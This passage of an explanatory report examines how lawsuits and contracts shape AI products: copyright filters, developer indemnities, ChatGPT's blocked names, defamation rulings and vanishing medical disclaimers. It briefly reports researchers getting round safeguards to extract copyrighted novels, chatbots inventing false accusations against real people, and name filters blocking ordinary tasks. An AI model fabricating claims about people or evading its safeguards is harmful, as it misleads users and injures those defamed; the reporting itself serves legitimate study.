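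According to the law firm Pillsbury, Anthropic stated in the agreement that it had already put the guardrails in place. It is unknown how many existed before the publishers sued. The agreement probably changed Claude's answers very little at first. It mainly stopped Anthropic from quietly dropping the guardrails later, for instance if they annoyed users or became expensive to run with a new model.

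The two sides disagreed about what the agreement meant. Universal Music Group told Music Business Worldwide that Anthropic was "effectively acknowledging the merits of our claims". An Anthropic spokesperson said that Claude "isn't designed to be used for copyright infringement" and that the agreement was consistent with the company's existing priorities, according to The Lawyer Mag's *AI company Anthropic agrees to chatbot ‘guardrails’ in lyrics lawsuit*.

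OpenAI took more of a risk with Sora 2, a video generator released in late September 2025. Users could make videos of well-known characters unless the owners opted out, and clips based on *Rick and Morty* and *SpongeBob SquarePants* soon appeared. Cartoon Brew reported that talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits".

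On 3 October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that rights holders would get "more granular control" over their characters, similar to the opt-in rule that already applied to real people's likenesses. They would be able to block their characters altogether, and OpenAI planned to share revenue with those who allowed their use, according to Reuters' *OpenAI unveils copyright controls as Disney rejects Sora app* (2025).

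The change seems to have preceded any lawsuit over Sora 2, since experts quoted at the time were still predicting them, but it followed days of complaints from the people most likely to sue. Piracy Monitor's *OpenAI CEO says Sora 2’s content moderation will improve ‘soon’* suggests that Altman may have anticipated a sharp response from the entertainment industry. Altman credited feedback from users and rights holders and did not mention lawsuits, but he also wrote that OpenAI had discussed the issue at length before launch. OpenAI had therefore foreseen the dispute and released Sora 2 under the looser rule anyway. If it expected lawsuits, that expectation affected only the rules it adopted after the launch.

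### How much copyrighted text models still produce

A filter stops a model from showing a memorised passage but leaves the passage in the model. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested how much of several books researchers could still extract from four commercial models released in 2025. The figures below are for the first Harry Potter novel and count only long passages that matched the original almost word for word.

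| Model | Share of the book obtained | Did the researchers have to get round safeguards? |
|---|---:|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a fair ranking, and all four companies have since released newer models. Still, the table shows that a commercial model could store nearly all of a copyrighted novel and that the safeguards of 2025 did not reliably prevent models from reproducing it. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced most of the book even though Google's interface has a recitation block.

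The study measured what a determined person could obtain, which is very different from what ordinary users see. Carlini and colleagues had found that Copilot rarely produces memorised code in normal use, and someone who wants to read Harry Potter has easier ways to get it. But a copyright owner preparing a lawsuit is also determined, so a filter that works for nearly every customer can still fail to stop them from collecting evidence.

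### The dispute over training

Many copyright owners object that filtering a model's output does nothing about their complaint that AI companies copied their work for training without permission or payment. Filters may even make the training harder to detect, since a publisher has less evidence that a company used its song if the model never quotes it. For example, the agreement between Anthropic and the music publishers covered Claude's output, but left the judge to decide on the publishers' request to stop Anthropic from training future models on unauthorised copies of their lyrics.

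Users face liability for a model's output. A software company that uses Copilot did not train the model, but it can breach a licence by selling a product that contains someone else's code. Friedman said in 2021 that Copilot's output belongs to the person operating it, which suggests that the operator may also be legally responsible for it. A filter helps protect these customers, and Microsoft later agreed to pay copyright claims against them only if they used it.

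Developers can also be liable for their models' output. In October 2025 the court let the publishers pursue claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by Claude's users (Loeb & Loeb, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, 2025). It found that they had plausibly alleged that Anthropic knowingly allowed Claude to produce the lyrics and profited from it. A working filter makes both allegations harder to prove.

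The guardrails probably reduce the harm done when a chatbot gives away lyrics that a licensed website pays to display. They do not reduce the harm of using songs without payment, and they remove only part of the company's legal exposure. Anthropic's later settlement with book authors concerned how the company had acquired their books, which no output filter could have changed.

### The cost of blocking lawful text

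A matching filter cannot determine whether a user is entitled to the text. In the thread *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search*, a developer reported that the system repeatedly cut off or withheld answers because of recitation when Gemini was asked to search and summarise the developer's own documents. In another thread, *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION*, a user reported the same block after asking for routine database code. These are individual complaints and do not show how often the problem occurs.

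GitHub's 2021 study estimated that if Copilot applied the search broadly, only about 17% of the matches would be real recitations. A filter that blocked every match would therefore suppress about five harmless suggestions for every real recitation. Many short pieces of code appear in thousands of projects because they are the conventional way to do something. Quotation for criticism or parody can also be lawful, but that depends on its purpose, which can't be determined from a text match.

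Expected liability gives companies little reason to fix filters that block lawful answers. A copyright owner can sue over a passage that the filter misses, while a programmer who loses a lawful answer can usually only complain or switch to a competitor. GitHub does let its customers allow matches and see where the code came from. This is also closer to what most open-source authors ask for, because their licences permit copying as long as they receive credit.

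## Copyright indemnities from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI

A copyright filter makes it less likely that a business will unknowingly publish someone else's work, but the business may still be sued over whatever the filter misses. In autumn 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each offered paying business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover their legal costs and damages if a copyright owner sued them over a model's output. The indemnities added to the developers' own legal exposure, so they were mainly a response to customers' fear of lawsuits rather than the developers' own.

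### Three promises in three months

Until then, most developers had disclaimed all responsibility for what their models produced, according to *OpenAI's Copyright Shield Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI Created Content*, by the law firm Proskauer. GitHub had offered some protection, but only for its coding assistant.

Microsoft announced its Copilot Copyright Commitment on 7 September 2023. Its president and its chief legal officer wrote that some customers were worried about infringement claims, which they called understandable given the questions authors and artists were raising (Smith and Nowbar, 2023, *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*). From 1 October, Microsoft would defend customers of its paid commercial Copilots against such claims and pay any judgment or settlement, as long as they had used the built-in filters. In November it extended the promise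 to companies building their own applications on OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud platform, and renamed it the Customer Copyright Commitment.

IBM made a similar promise on 28 September, and Google followed on 12 October. In *Shared fate*, two Google executives, Suggs and Venables (2023), described an indemnity in two parts. The first covers claims that Google infringed someone's rights by training its models on their work. They acknowledged that this was "not a new protection", since Google's general indemnity for its services already covered it, but said that customers had asked for explicit confirmation. The second part, which was new, covers claims over the models' output. Google called the approach an industry first, although Microsoft had already promised, in the same words, to "assume responsibility for the potential legal risks involved".

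Sam Altman announced OpenAI's Copyright Shield at a developer conference in November. It covered ChatGPT Enterprise and the API that other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. Mollod reports in *Anthropic Joins the Party Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* that Anthropic announced its own indemnity on 19 December, two months after music publishers sued it over song lyrics.

By September 2023 the programmers' suit over Copilot was under way, and authors had sued OpenAI and Meta. These lawsuits targeted developers, but any business that published a model's output could see that it might be sued next. In a Q&A published with the announcement, Microsoft (2023) said it had named the promise after copyright partly because it anticipated further claims "to test the contours of the law".

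### What the contracts cover

Suppose a retailer uses ChatGPT Enterprise to write a buying guide, and a magazine publisher sues the retailer because several paragraphs match one of its articles. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, the retailer must notify OpenAI promptly and help with the defence. OpenAI then chooses the lawyers, controls any settlement and pays the costs and damages. It needs the retailer's consent to settle unless the settlement leaves the retailer with no liability, no loss of rights and nothing to admit.

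If OpenAI thinks its service is likely to attract an infringement claim, it can also buy the necessary rights or change the service. If neither is feasible, it can end the contract and refund what the customer has prepaid for unused services. The indemnity therefore protects the retailer financially but does not guarantee that it can keep using the product.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often customers have invoked these promises, because a customer starts the process with a private notice and the developer's lawyers may settle the dispute before it reaches a court.

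The table compares the main terms, drawing on Microsoft's product terms, OpenAI's *Service terms* of November 2026 and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Google's exclusions come from contract wording reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

| | Who gets the output indemnity | Claims | Main exclusions | Cap on the indemnity | Free users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Commercial customers of paid Copilots and other listed products | Intellectual property claims over output | Disabled safeguards; infringement the customer knew or should have known was likely; input used without rights; trademark claims over output used in trade; missing required mitigations | Depends on the customer's licensing agreement | No |
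| Google Cloud | Paying customers of listed Cloud and Workspace services | Intellectual property claims over training data and output | Intentional infringement; use after notice of a claim; customisation data used without rights; trademark claims over output used in trade | Depends on the customer's main contract | No |
| OpenAI | Customers of the developer interface and of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | Intellectual property claims over output and the service itself | Unused or disabled safeguards; likely infringement; modified or combined output; input used without rights; trademark claims over output used in trade; third-party content | None in the 2025 agreement | No |
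| Anthropic | Customers who pay under its commercial terms | Intellectual property claims over training data and output | Claims arising from modification, combination with other technology or customers' data; known or foreseeable infringement; patented inventions in output; trademark claims over output used in trade | None | No |

The exclusions can remove much of the protection a buyer might expect from the announcements. OpenAI's promise does not cover output that the customer has "modified, transformed, or used in combination" with other companies' products. Few businesses publish a draft without editing it, and almost every programmer combines generated code with other software. A court or arbitrator might read the clause narrowly, but as written it excludes a lot of ordinary use. Anthropic also excludes modifications and combinations, but only to the extent that the claim arises from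 them.

All four companies exclude trademark claims that arise from using the output in trade. If a model draws a logo that resembles a competitor's, the customer decides whether to print it on a product, so the developer has little control over the resulting dispute. Google also stops covering output that the customer uses after a rights holder complains about it, so the customer has a strong reason to withdraw it at once, even if the complaint is weak.

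The promises on training data probably cost the developers less than they appear to, because an author who objects to the training will usually prefer to sue the developer, which did the training and has the money to pay. OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms* expressly included training data in the indemnity for the service. The equivalent clause in its 2025 agreement does not mention training data, so the protection is less explicit than Google's or Anthropic's.

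### How the conditions became a technical standard

Microsoft's customers can lose their protection by setting up a product incorrectly. For an ordinary Copilot whose safety systems are fixed, there is nothing extra to configure. A company that builds its own application on Azure has more control over what the model does, and therefore has more conditions to meet. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets out the requirements, most of which took effect on 1 December 2023:

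1. Every application must include a metaprompt, a standing instruction that the model receives along with each user's request, directing it to prevent copyright infringement.
2. The customer must test the application for copied material, for example by red teaming, and deal with any significant copying that continues. It must keep a report of the results and give it to Microsoft if a claim arises.
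3. An application that generates code must run a filter for protected code. The filter can either block a match or label it with its source's licence, but in the second case the customer must obey the licence.
4. An application that generates open-ended text, such as journalism, must block matches with protected text. Labelling them is not enough.
5. Both code and text applications must also block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.
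6. A customer can let output reach the user before the filter has finished checking it. If the filter then flags a passage, Microsoft will not cover that passage, unless it is code and the customer complies with its licence. Microsoft added this rule in May 2024.
7. Image generation, speech transcription and other uses need only the metaprompt and the testing.
8. GitHub Copilot has a separate rule. Customers must set its filter to block matching code, or obey the licences of the matches it shows them.

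A customer who asks Microsoft to defend a claim must show that it met all the relevant requirements. Microsoft generally gives customers six months to comply with a new requirement, but requirements for a new product can apply from launch.

SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) reports that Microsoft extended this approach in August 2026, applying a single rule to every covered product with configurable instructions or safety systems, even if the customer keeps the default settings. Microsoft publishes the requirements on a separate page, so it can change them without changing the contract. A company defending output from the previous year may need to find out which requirements applied when the model produced it.

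Lawyers wrote these conditions to limit what Microsoft might have to pay, but engineers at thousands of other companies have to implement them by running the required filters and tests and keeping the required records. Compliance determines whether Microsoft or the customer pays, but it is no defence in court, because a company can infringe copyright without being careless.

Even so, the conditions can give a customer a much stronger reason to use a filter. Suppose a software company has a 0.1% chance each year of a copyright claim that would cost it $5 million, an expected cost of $5,000. A filter would halve the chance, saving $2,500, but would waste $4,000 of programmers' time by interrupting them. Without an indemnity, the company leaves the filter off. With an indemnity that applies only when the filter is on, switching it on saves the whole $5,000, so the company uses it. This halves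 the chance that the company copies someone's code, which benefits the people who wrote the code.

The same company now has less reason to take precautions not on Microsoft's list, such as having an employee compare important passages with published work. *Why Microsoft's Copilot Copyright Commitment may not mean much for customers (yet)* (Foley, 2023) quotes Michael Cherry, an analyst who expected customers to assume that the promise let them use Copilot as much as they liked. He thought they might be wrong, because the promise excludes material that the customer had no right to put into Copilot. People often do not know whether they have that right, especially when it depends on fair use, so Cherry thought the condition could be a "Get Out of Jail Free" card for Microsoft.

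### What a copyright claim could cost

American copyright law allows the owner of a registered work to claim statutory damages without proving any financial loss. The law usually sets these at $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, however many copies the defendant made, but allows up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A customer that copies one magazine article would normally owe at most $30,000, and its lawyers might well cost more. A developer that copies a whole library could owe damages for every registered work in it.

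Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, partly from its own funds, to settle with book authors, and a California judge gave preliminary approval in autumn 2025, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). The settlement covered about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,100 each before the authors' legal fees. Anthropic would have owed about $360 million at the statutory minimum of $750 a work, and about $72 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement. The settlement was about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum, but the maximum was large enough to make a trial dangerous even if the authors were unlikely to win that much.

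The settlement is a poor guide to the cost of an indemnity because it did not concern what customers published. Authors sued Anthropic directly, so no customer needed defending. Anthropic had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training models on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic could have avoided the piracy claim by buying the books.

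A claim against a customer would probably involve only a few works. Suppose a developer has 100,000 business customers, each paying $10,000 a year, and one in a thousand faces a claim each year over ten works. Settling at Anthropic's rate of $3,100 a work would cost $31,000 per claim, and defending it might cost another $500,000. The developer would pay about $53 million a year, or 5% of its $1 billion revenue, and almost all of that would be legal fees. The indemnity would pay for itself if it attracted about 6% more customers, ignoring the cost of serving them.

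Claims may not arrive independently, as this estimate assumes, because the customers all use the same few models. If a court ruled that a common kind of output infringed copyright, thousands of customers could face claims at once, and a developer that had promised to pay without a cap would have to defend them all. The exclusions matter most in this situation, and the developer would have good reason to enforce them strictly.

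### Why developers took on the risk

The indemnities may be a sign of confidence. Sellers can afford generous warranties on products that rarely fail, so buyers may reasonably treat a warranty as evidence of quality. Copilot's suggestions rarely matched public code, and Smith and Nowbar gave Microsoft's filters as one reason for making the promise. The limits of the indemnities partly fit this explanation. OpenAI excludes beta services and a tool that generates synthetic voices, while Google Cloud covers only generally available versions of its models. The developers seem less willing to cover products that they have tested less thoroughly or whose legal risks are less familiar. However, they are expressing confidence only in output from customers who have followed their conditions, which is a much weaker claim than that their models do not infringe copyright.

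The promises also work as insurance for buyers. A small business cannot easily judge how likely a model is to reproduce copyrighted material, whereas the developer knows what it trained the model on, builds the filters and can spread the cost of an expensive lawsuit over all its customers. Smith and Nowbar argued that since Microsoft charged for Copilot, any legal trouble it caused should be "our problem rather than our customers' problem". They added that Microsoft had defended customers against patent claims for about two decades. In this respect, an indemnity for AI output extends an ordinary feature of software contracts.

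The evidence that the indemnities were meant to help sales is stronger. Microsoft and Google both said they were responding to customers' concerns. Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* concluded that corporate legal teams, who often must approve purchases, seemed to be a key motivation for Google's new terms. TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* similarly described the promise as protection for nervous buyers and a way for Microsoft to present itself as a leader. The developers also excluded free users, who can infringe copyright as easily as paying users but bring in no subscription revenue. Microsoft's main competitors matched its offer within a few months, which suggests they were worried about losing customers.

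The indemnities' effect on the release itself is less clear. Foley reported that 600 companies were still testing Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for Word, Excel and other office programs, when Microsoft made its promise. The promise took effect on 1 October 2023, a month before Microsoft put the product on general sale to large companies, so it removed a likely objection from buyers before the launch. But there is no sign that Microsoft would have delayed the launch without it, so the indemnity more likely increased the number of early buyers than brought the date forward.

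An indemnity lets a developer release a model that sometimes copies protected work, and sell it to cautious companies, without first eliminating the copying, so it partly substitutes for improving the product. But its conditions also lead more businesses to use filters, so it may have reduced copying by those that would otherwise have turned them off.

### Injury and misuse

The same developers offer much less protection against other kinds of harm. Microsoft's launch terms excluded defamation and false light (portraying someone misleadingly). Loeb & Loeb's *ChatGPT to Indemnify Business Customers for Copyright Claims* (2023) noted that OpenAI's Copyright Shield also appeared to exclude defamation. OpenAI has since extended its indemnity to intellectual property in general, but it still does not cover a customer that publishes a model's false accusation against a real person.

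For physical injury, Microsoft reverses the promise. Its terms for online services define "High-Risk Use" as any use in which a failure could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. The customer undertakes such use at its own risk and must indemnify Microsoft, without any cap, against the resulting claims, including claims that Microsoft designed the service negligently. Many of the suppliers that stayed in the medical implant market in the 1990s demanded similar indemnities from their buyers.

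OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires customers to cover claims related to the applications they build, the content they handle, or use that breaks the agreement. If a company builds a health adviser on an OpenAI model and a patient sues both over bad advice, OpenAI can ask the company to pay for OpenAI's defence and damages. The earlier contract made customers responsible for claims over their input. The 2025 version refers to "Customer Content", which appears to include the model's output too. OpenAI's current service terms also make users responsible for what its AI agents do on their behalf, including purchases.

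Anthropic asks its customers for a narrower indemnity. They must cover claims over the data they supply and over uses that break its rules, but not every claim involving their applications. If a permitted use injures someone, neither Anthropic nor the customer has to indemnify the other, and a court would decide how much each owes the victim. However, Anthropic limits what the customer could recover from it under the contract to the fees paid in the previous 12 months.

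OpenAI has a similar limit, with exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities. If a customer pays OpenAI $200,000 a year and loses a $2 million copyright case over unmodified output, the indemnity could cover the whole sum. If an error by the same model injured someone and cost the customer $2 million, the customer could normally recover no more than $200,000 from OpenAI.

Developers have reasonable grounds for treating copyright infringement differently from harm caused by wrong answers. A copyright filter works in much the same way for every customer, but the danger of a wrong answer depends on whether the customer uses the model in a game or a hospital. The customer knows how the model will be used and the developer may not, though the developer usually knows more about how often the model makes mistakes. Customers also seem to have pressed harder for protection from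 copyright claims, which were already in the news, than from injury claims that nobody had yet brought.

The clauses on injury are weak evidence that developers foresaw particular harms from AI. A contract from Google Cloud (2019), written before the current generation of chatbots, already made customers solely liable for failures in high-risk activities. Software companies had long used such terms, and AI developers could apply them to new products.

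An injured person can still sue the developer, because that person never agreed to these contracts. The contracts determine whether the developer can then recover the money from its customer. If the claim is modest and the customer is large, it probably can, which gives the developer less financial reason to guard against dangerous uses of the model. If the injury costs more than the customer owns, the customer can cover only part of the loss, and the developer could have to pay the rest.

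## Disclaimers and blocked names: false statements and medical advice

Developers' copyright indemnities do not cover defamation (false statements that damage a person's reputation). Copyright filters do not prevent it either, because they look for text that matches an index, and a chatbot that falsely accuses a real person of a crime is usually writing a new sentence. Developers have mostly relied on disclaimers that the model makes mistakes, and OpenAI has also stopped ChatGPT from writing certain names. Disclaimers have had mixed success in court. Models have largely stopped including them in medical answers, where a mistake can injure the reader.

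### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message instead of writing the name "David Mayer". Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists five other blocked names that people soon found: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), the cause was a hard-coded filter, a fixed rule outside the language model that reacted to the names in any context.

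Two of the blocks clearly followed complaints. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT generated a claim that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had been a whistleblower. TechSpot reported that OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false statements. A Techdirt reader noticed the block on Hood's name about a month after the threat. Turley, an American law professor, complained in April 2023 that ChatGPT had generated a false sexual harassment claim against him and a made-up newspaper article to support it (404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* quotes his account).

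The reasons for the other blocks are less clear. Zittrain is a Harvard professor, Faber is a television news anchor, and Scorza was then a board member of Italy's data protection authority. Some of them may have asked OpenAI to remove their personal data, as European privacy law allows. Sandra Wachter of Oxford University suggested in Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?* that the legal risk of false statements might explain some of the blocks, but this was an outsider's guess.

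OpenAI explained only one of the blocked names, telling reporters that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. ChatGPT could soon write that name again. According to the headline of Cuthbertson (2024), *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, the company would not explain the rest. Hood's case is still fairly strong evidence that an expected lawsuit changed a product, because he had identified a specific falsehood and threatened a specific legal claim, and the block appeared within weeks.

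Blocking a name is very cheap. Suppose a complaint has a 5% chance of becoming a lawsuit that would cost OpenAI $1 million in lawyers' fees and damages. The expected cost of the complaint is $50,000, while adding a name to a blocklist might take an engineer an hour. Correcting the model would cost much more and might not work, since engineers cannot delete one false statement from a language model as an editor can from a web page.

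Most of the harm from blocking names falls on users. Anyone else called David Mayer could not have ChatGPT draft a letter in his name, and a teacher could not have it sort a class list that included him. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, noted this problem and warned that people might exploit the blocks, for example by putting a blocked name in a document to stop ChatGPT from summarising it. The block on Hood's name also kept users from learning that he had helped expose the bribery.

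The block probably did reduce the harm to Hood, at least in ChatGPT. But the programmer Willison (2024), commenting on the Ars Technica report, pointed out that OpenAI's API was unaffected, so other companies' products could still use the model to write about him. The block also did not help people who had not complained, including those who never found out what ChatGPT wrote about them.

American defamation law gives companies some reason to wait for a complaint. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A company can hardly know about a falsehood that its model has just generated for a single user. Once the victim complains to the company, it can no longer claim ignorance, and any repetition carries more legal risk.

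### What the warnings did in *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link. After further requests, it invented a summary in which the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, doubted the accusation and established within about an hour and a half that it was false. The ABA Journal reported that he never published it.

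On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the order at length. Cason gave three independent grounds:

1. The output was not defamatory. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact without checking it, and Riehl did not believe it.
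2. OpenAI was not at fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading". Cason also rejected the argument that releasing a model known to make mistakes is negligent in itself, because that would amount to strict liability.
3. Walters had no damages to recover. He conceded that the output had not harmed him, and he had not asked for a retraction, which Georgia law required before he could seek punitive damages.

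The warnings supported the first ground and the finding that OpenAI had not acted with actual malice. The third ground did not depend on the warnings, so Walters would have lost even without them.

Riehl had also seen more than the general notice that ChatGPT can be wrong. AEI, an American think tank, notes that ChatGPT had told him it could not read the document and had no information about the period in which the lawsuit was filed. He also knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on a reader who knows less and sees only a line of small print. Goldman, a law professor, observes that these lawsuits would be pointless if such disclaimers were enough to defeat a claim.

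Goldman is also uneasy about judging OpenAI by industry standards, since a company of its size largely sets them. A smaller developer might find them hard to meet. But the ruling rewards developers for reducing errors as well as warning about them.

Winning the case was expensive for OpenAI. Goldman counted at least six defence lawyers from three firms. According to Walters's filing in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), the court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, so OpenAI had to defend it for another 16 months. A disclaimer can make a developer less likely to be held liable, but it may do little to reduce defence costs.

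### Later rulings that went differently

Google cited *Walters* when Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued it in Delaware. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI products made false statements about him, including that he had raped a minor and shot a man in the leg. Judge Adams (2026) refused in July to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She did not decide whether Google had defamed Starbuck, because at this stage a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and asks only whether he could conceivably win.

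Google argued that its accuracy warnings made it unreasonable to believe the statements. Adams declined to consider this argument yet, because she had no evidence of the warnings' wording, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read the statements about Starbuck had seen the warnings. The Georgia court had addressed those questions only after both sides had gathered evidence. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, and the lack of such proof had weakened Walters's case.

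Another difference was that Starbuck had given Google notice. He complained publicly about its chatbot Bard in December 2023, and a Google employee corresponded with him about it. His lawsuit concerns 22 statements from August to October 2025, all made after he had written twice to Google's legal department. If he can show that the people responsible knew of the falsehoods and did nothing, a general disclaimer may not help Google much.

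Starbuck says that answers from Google's AI put the number of people who had received falsehoods about him at 2,843,917 and described a deliberate political bias in its design. Google replied that these answers were unreliable. Adams thought they might prove unreliable but would not disregard them before seeing evidence. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar statements and then dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

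Germany's Regional Court of Hamburg went further in September 2025, issuing a temporary injunction against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, after Grok falsely claimed that Campact, a campaign group, received taxpayers' money (heise online's *LG Hamburg*).

The Munich ruling (LG München I, 2026) deals more directly with warnings. Google shows a generated summary, called an "AI Overview", above some search results. When users searched for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview answered "Yes" and described subscription traps and other dishonest practices. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, a connection none of the linked pages made.

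Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a company does not escape responsibility for a false statement just because readers could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, which many people read without opening the paper. The overview was understandable on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of its value.

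This is awkward for any company that sells AI answers as a way to save time. A prominent enough warning might have helped Google in Munich, but Google would also have been telling users that they still needed to do the work themselves.

The ruling orders Google to stop or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation, but it awards no damages. Such an injunction requires no proof of fault, so OpenAI's main defences in *Walters* would have mattered less. Google planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other people's pages. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) contrasts the two decisions, although the Berlin case did not involve defamation. Vetrugno, in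 *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, expects Germany's Federal Court of Justice to take up the question in an appeal from a third court.

The Munich case also produced a better correction than blocking a name would have. After the publishers complained, the overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google attributed the change to an update by machine learning. The court still issued the injunction, because nothing prevented the old claims from returning.

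In England, a claim like Walters's would probably fail for lack of serious harm, since only one person saw the statement and he did not believe it, according to *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026). But Tedone expects disclaimers to lose force as chatbots become more accurate and people get used to trusting them. If so, a developer cannot assume that the wording that worked in 2025 will work for a much better model.

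### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

A medical disclaimer usually reaches the person at risk, whereas the person injured by a defamatory statement is someone other than the reader and may never have seen the disclaimer. A medical warning could therefore prevent an injury, and it could help a developer argue that the user should have known better. If a court applies product liability to the model, omitting the warning can also create liability. A company worried about medical lawsuits would seem to have good reason to keep its disclaimers.

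Medical disclaimers became much rarer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The study used 500 physician-reviewed medical questions that patients often ask online, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. It also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, with simple prompts such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" Each model received each question or image three times between February and April 2025.

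The researchers counted as disclaimers only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor did not count. The results for the written questions were as follows.

| Year of model | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---:|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | Models from all five companies | 7.5% |
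| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, so it is weak evidence about the industry that year. But the disclaimer rate also fell across OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. The 2024 average would have been much lower without Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers.

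The result for images is less certain. Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But their figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model, are 26.9% for mammograms, 68.8% for chest X-rays and 26.0% for skin images. Averaging the four 2025 models equally gives about 10%, so disclaimers on images may have fallen by only about half. They disappeared at OpenAI and xAI, whose GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none.

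The study understates how much warning users received. It tested the models through their APIs, which leave out the notices that apps display around the conversation, such as ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes. And an answer that tells someone with chest pain to go to hospital immediately may protect them better than one that explains that the model is not a doctor.

### Why developers may have dropped them

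OpenAI still tells consumers in its terms of use not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice, and Microsoft's terms still leave business customers with the risk of uses that could cause injury. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records, but said that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Developers have moved further into health while still formally stating that they do not practise medicine.

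Terms of use may have made companies feel safer removing disclaimers from their models' answers, but they do not explain the timing, because the companies already had such terms when their models gave disclaimers more often. The terms are also an imperfect substitute for disclaimers in the answers, because few people read them. In *Walters*, it helped OpenAI that Riehl had seen the warnings himself.

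Greater accuracy may also help explain the fall in disclaimers. Across the image tests, models that made better diagnoses gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). But newer models tended to do both, so the correlation does not show that one caused the other. On mammograms, GPT-4o's disclaimer rate fell from 11.7% in its May 2024 version to 1.7% in August and zero in November. That looks more like a deliberate change of style, or a side effect of training, than a response to a sudden improvement in reading mammograms.

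The use of disclaimers on written questions doesn't fit a careful assessment of danger either. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% on medication, where a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction can kill. With images, however, the models gave more disclaimers when the picture showed signs of disease.

Users' annoyance and competition are both plausible reasons for dropping the disclaimers. Someone who asks ten questions about a blood test does not want to read ten times that the model is not a doctor, and developers train their models partly on which answers people prefer. A model that kept the disclaimer would seem more tiresome than its rivals. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers may have put fluency and engagement first, but the researchers had no access to the companies' decisions and tested neither explanation.

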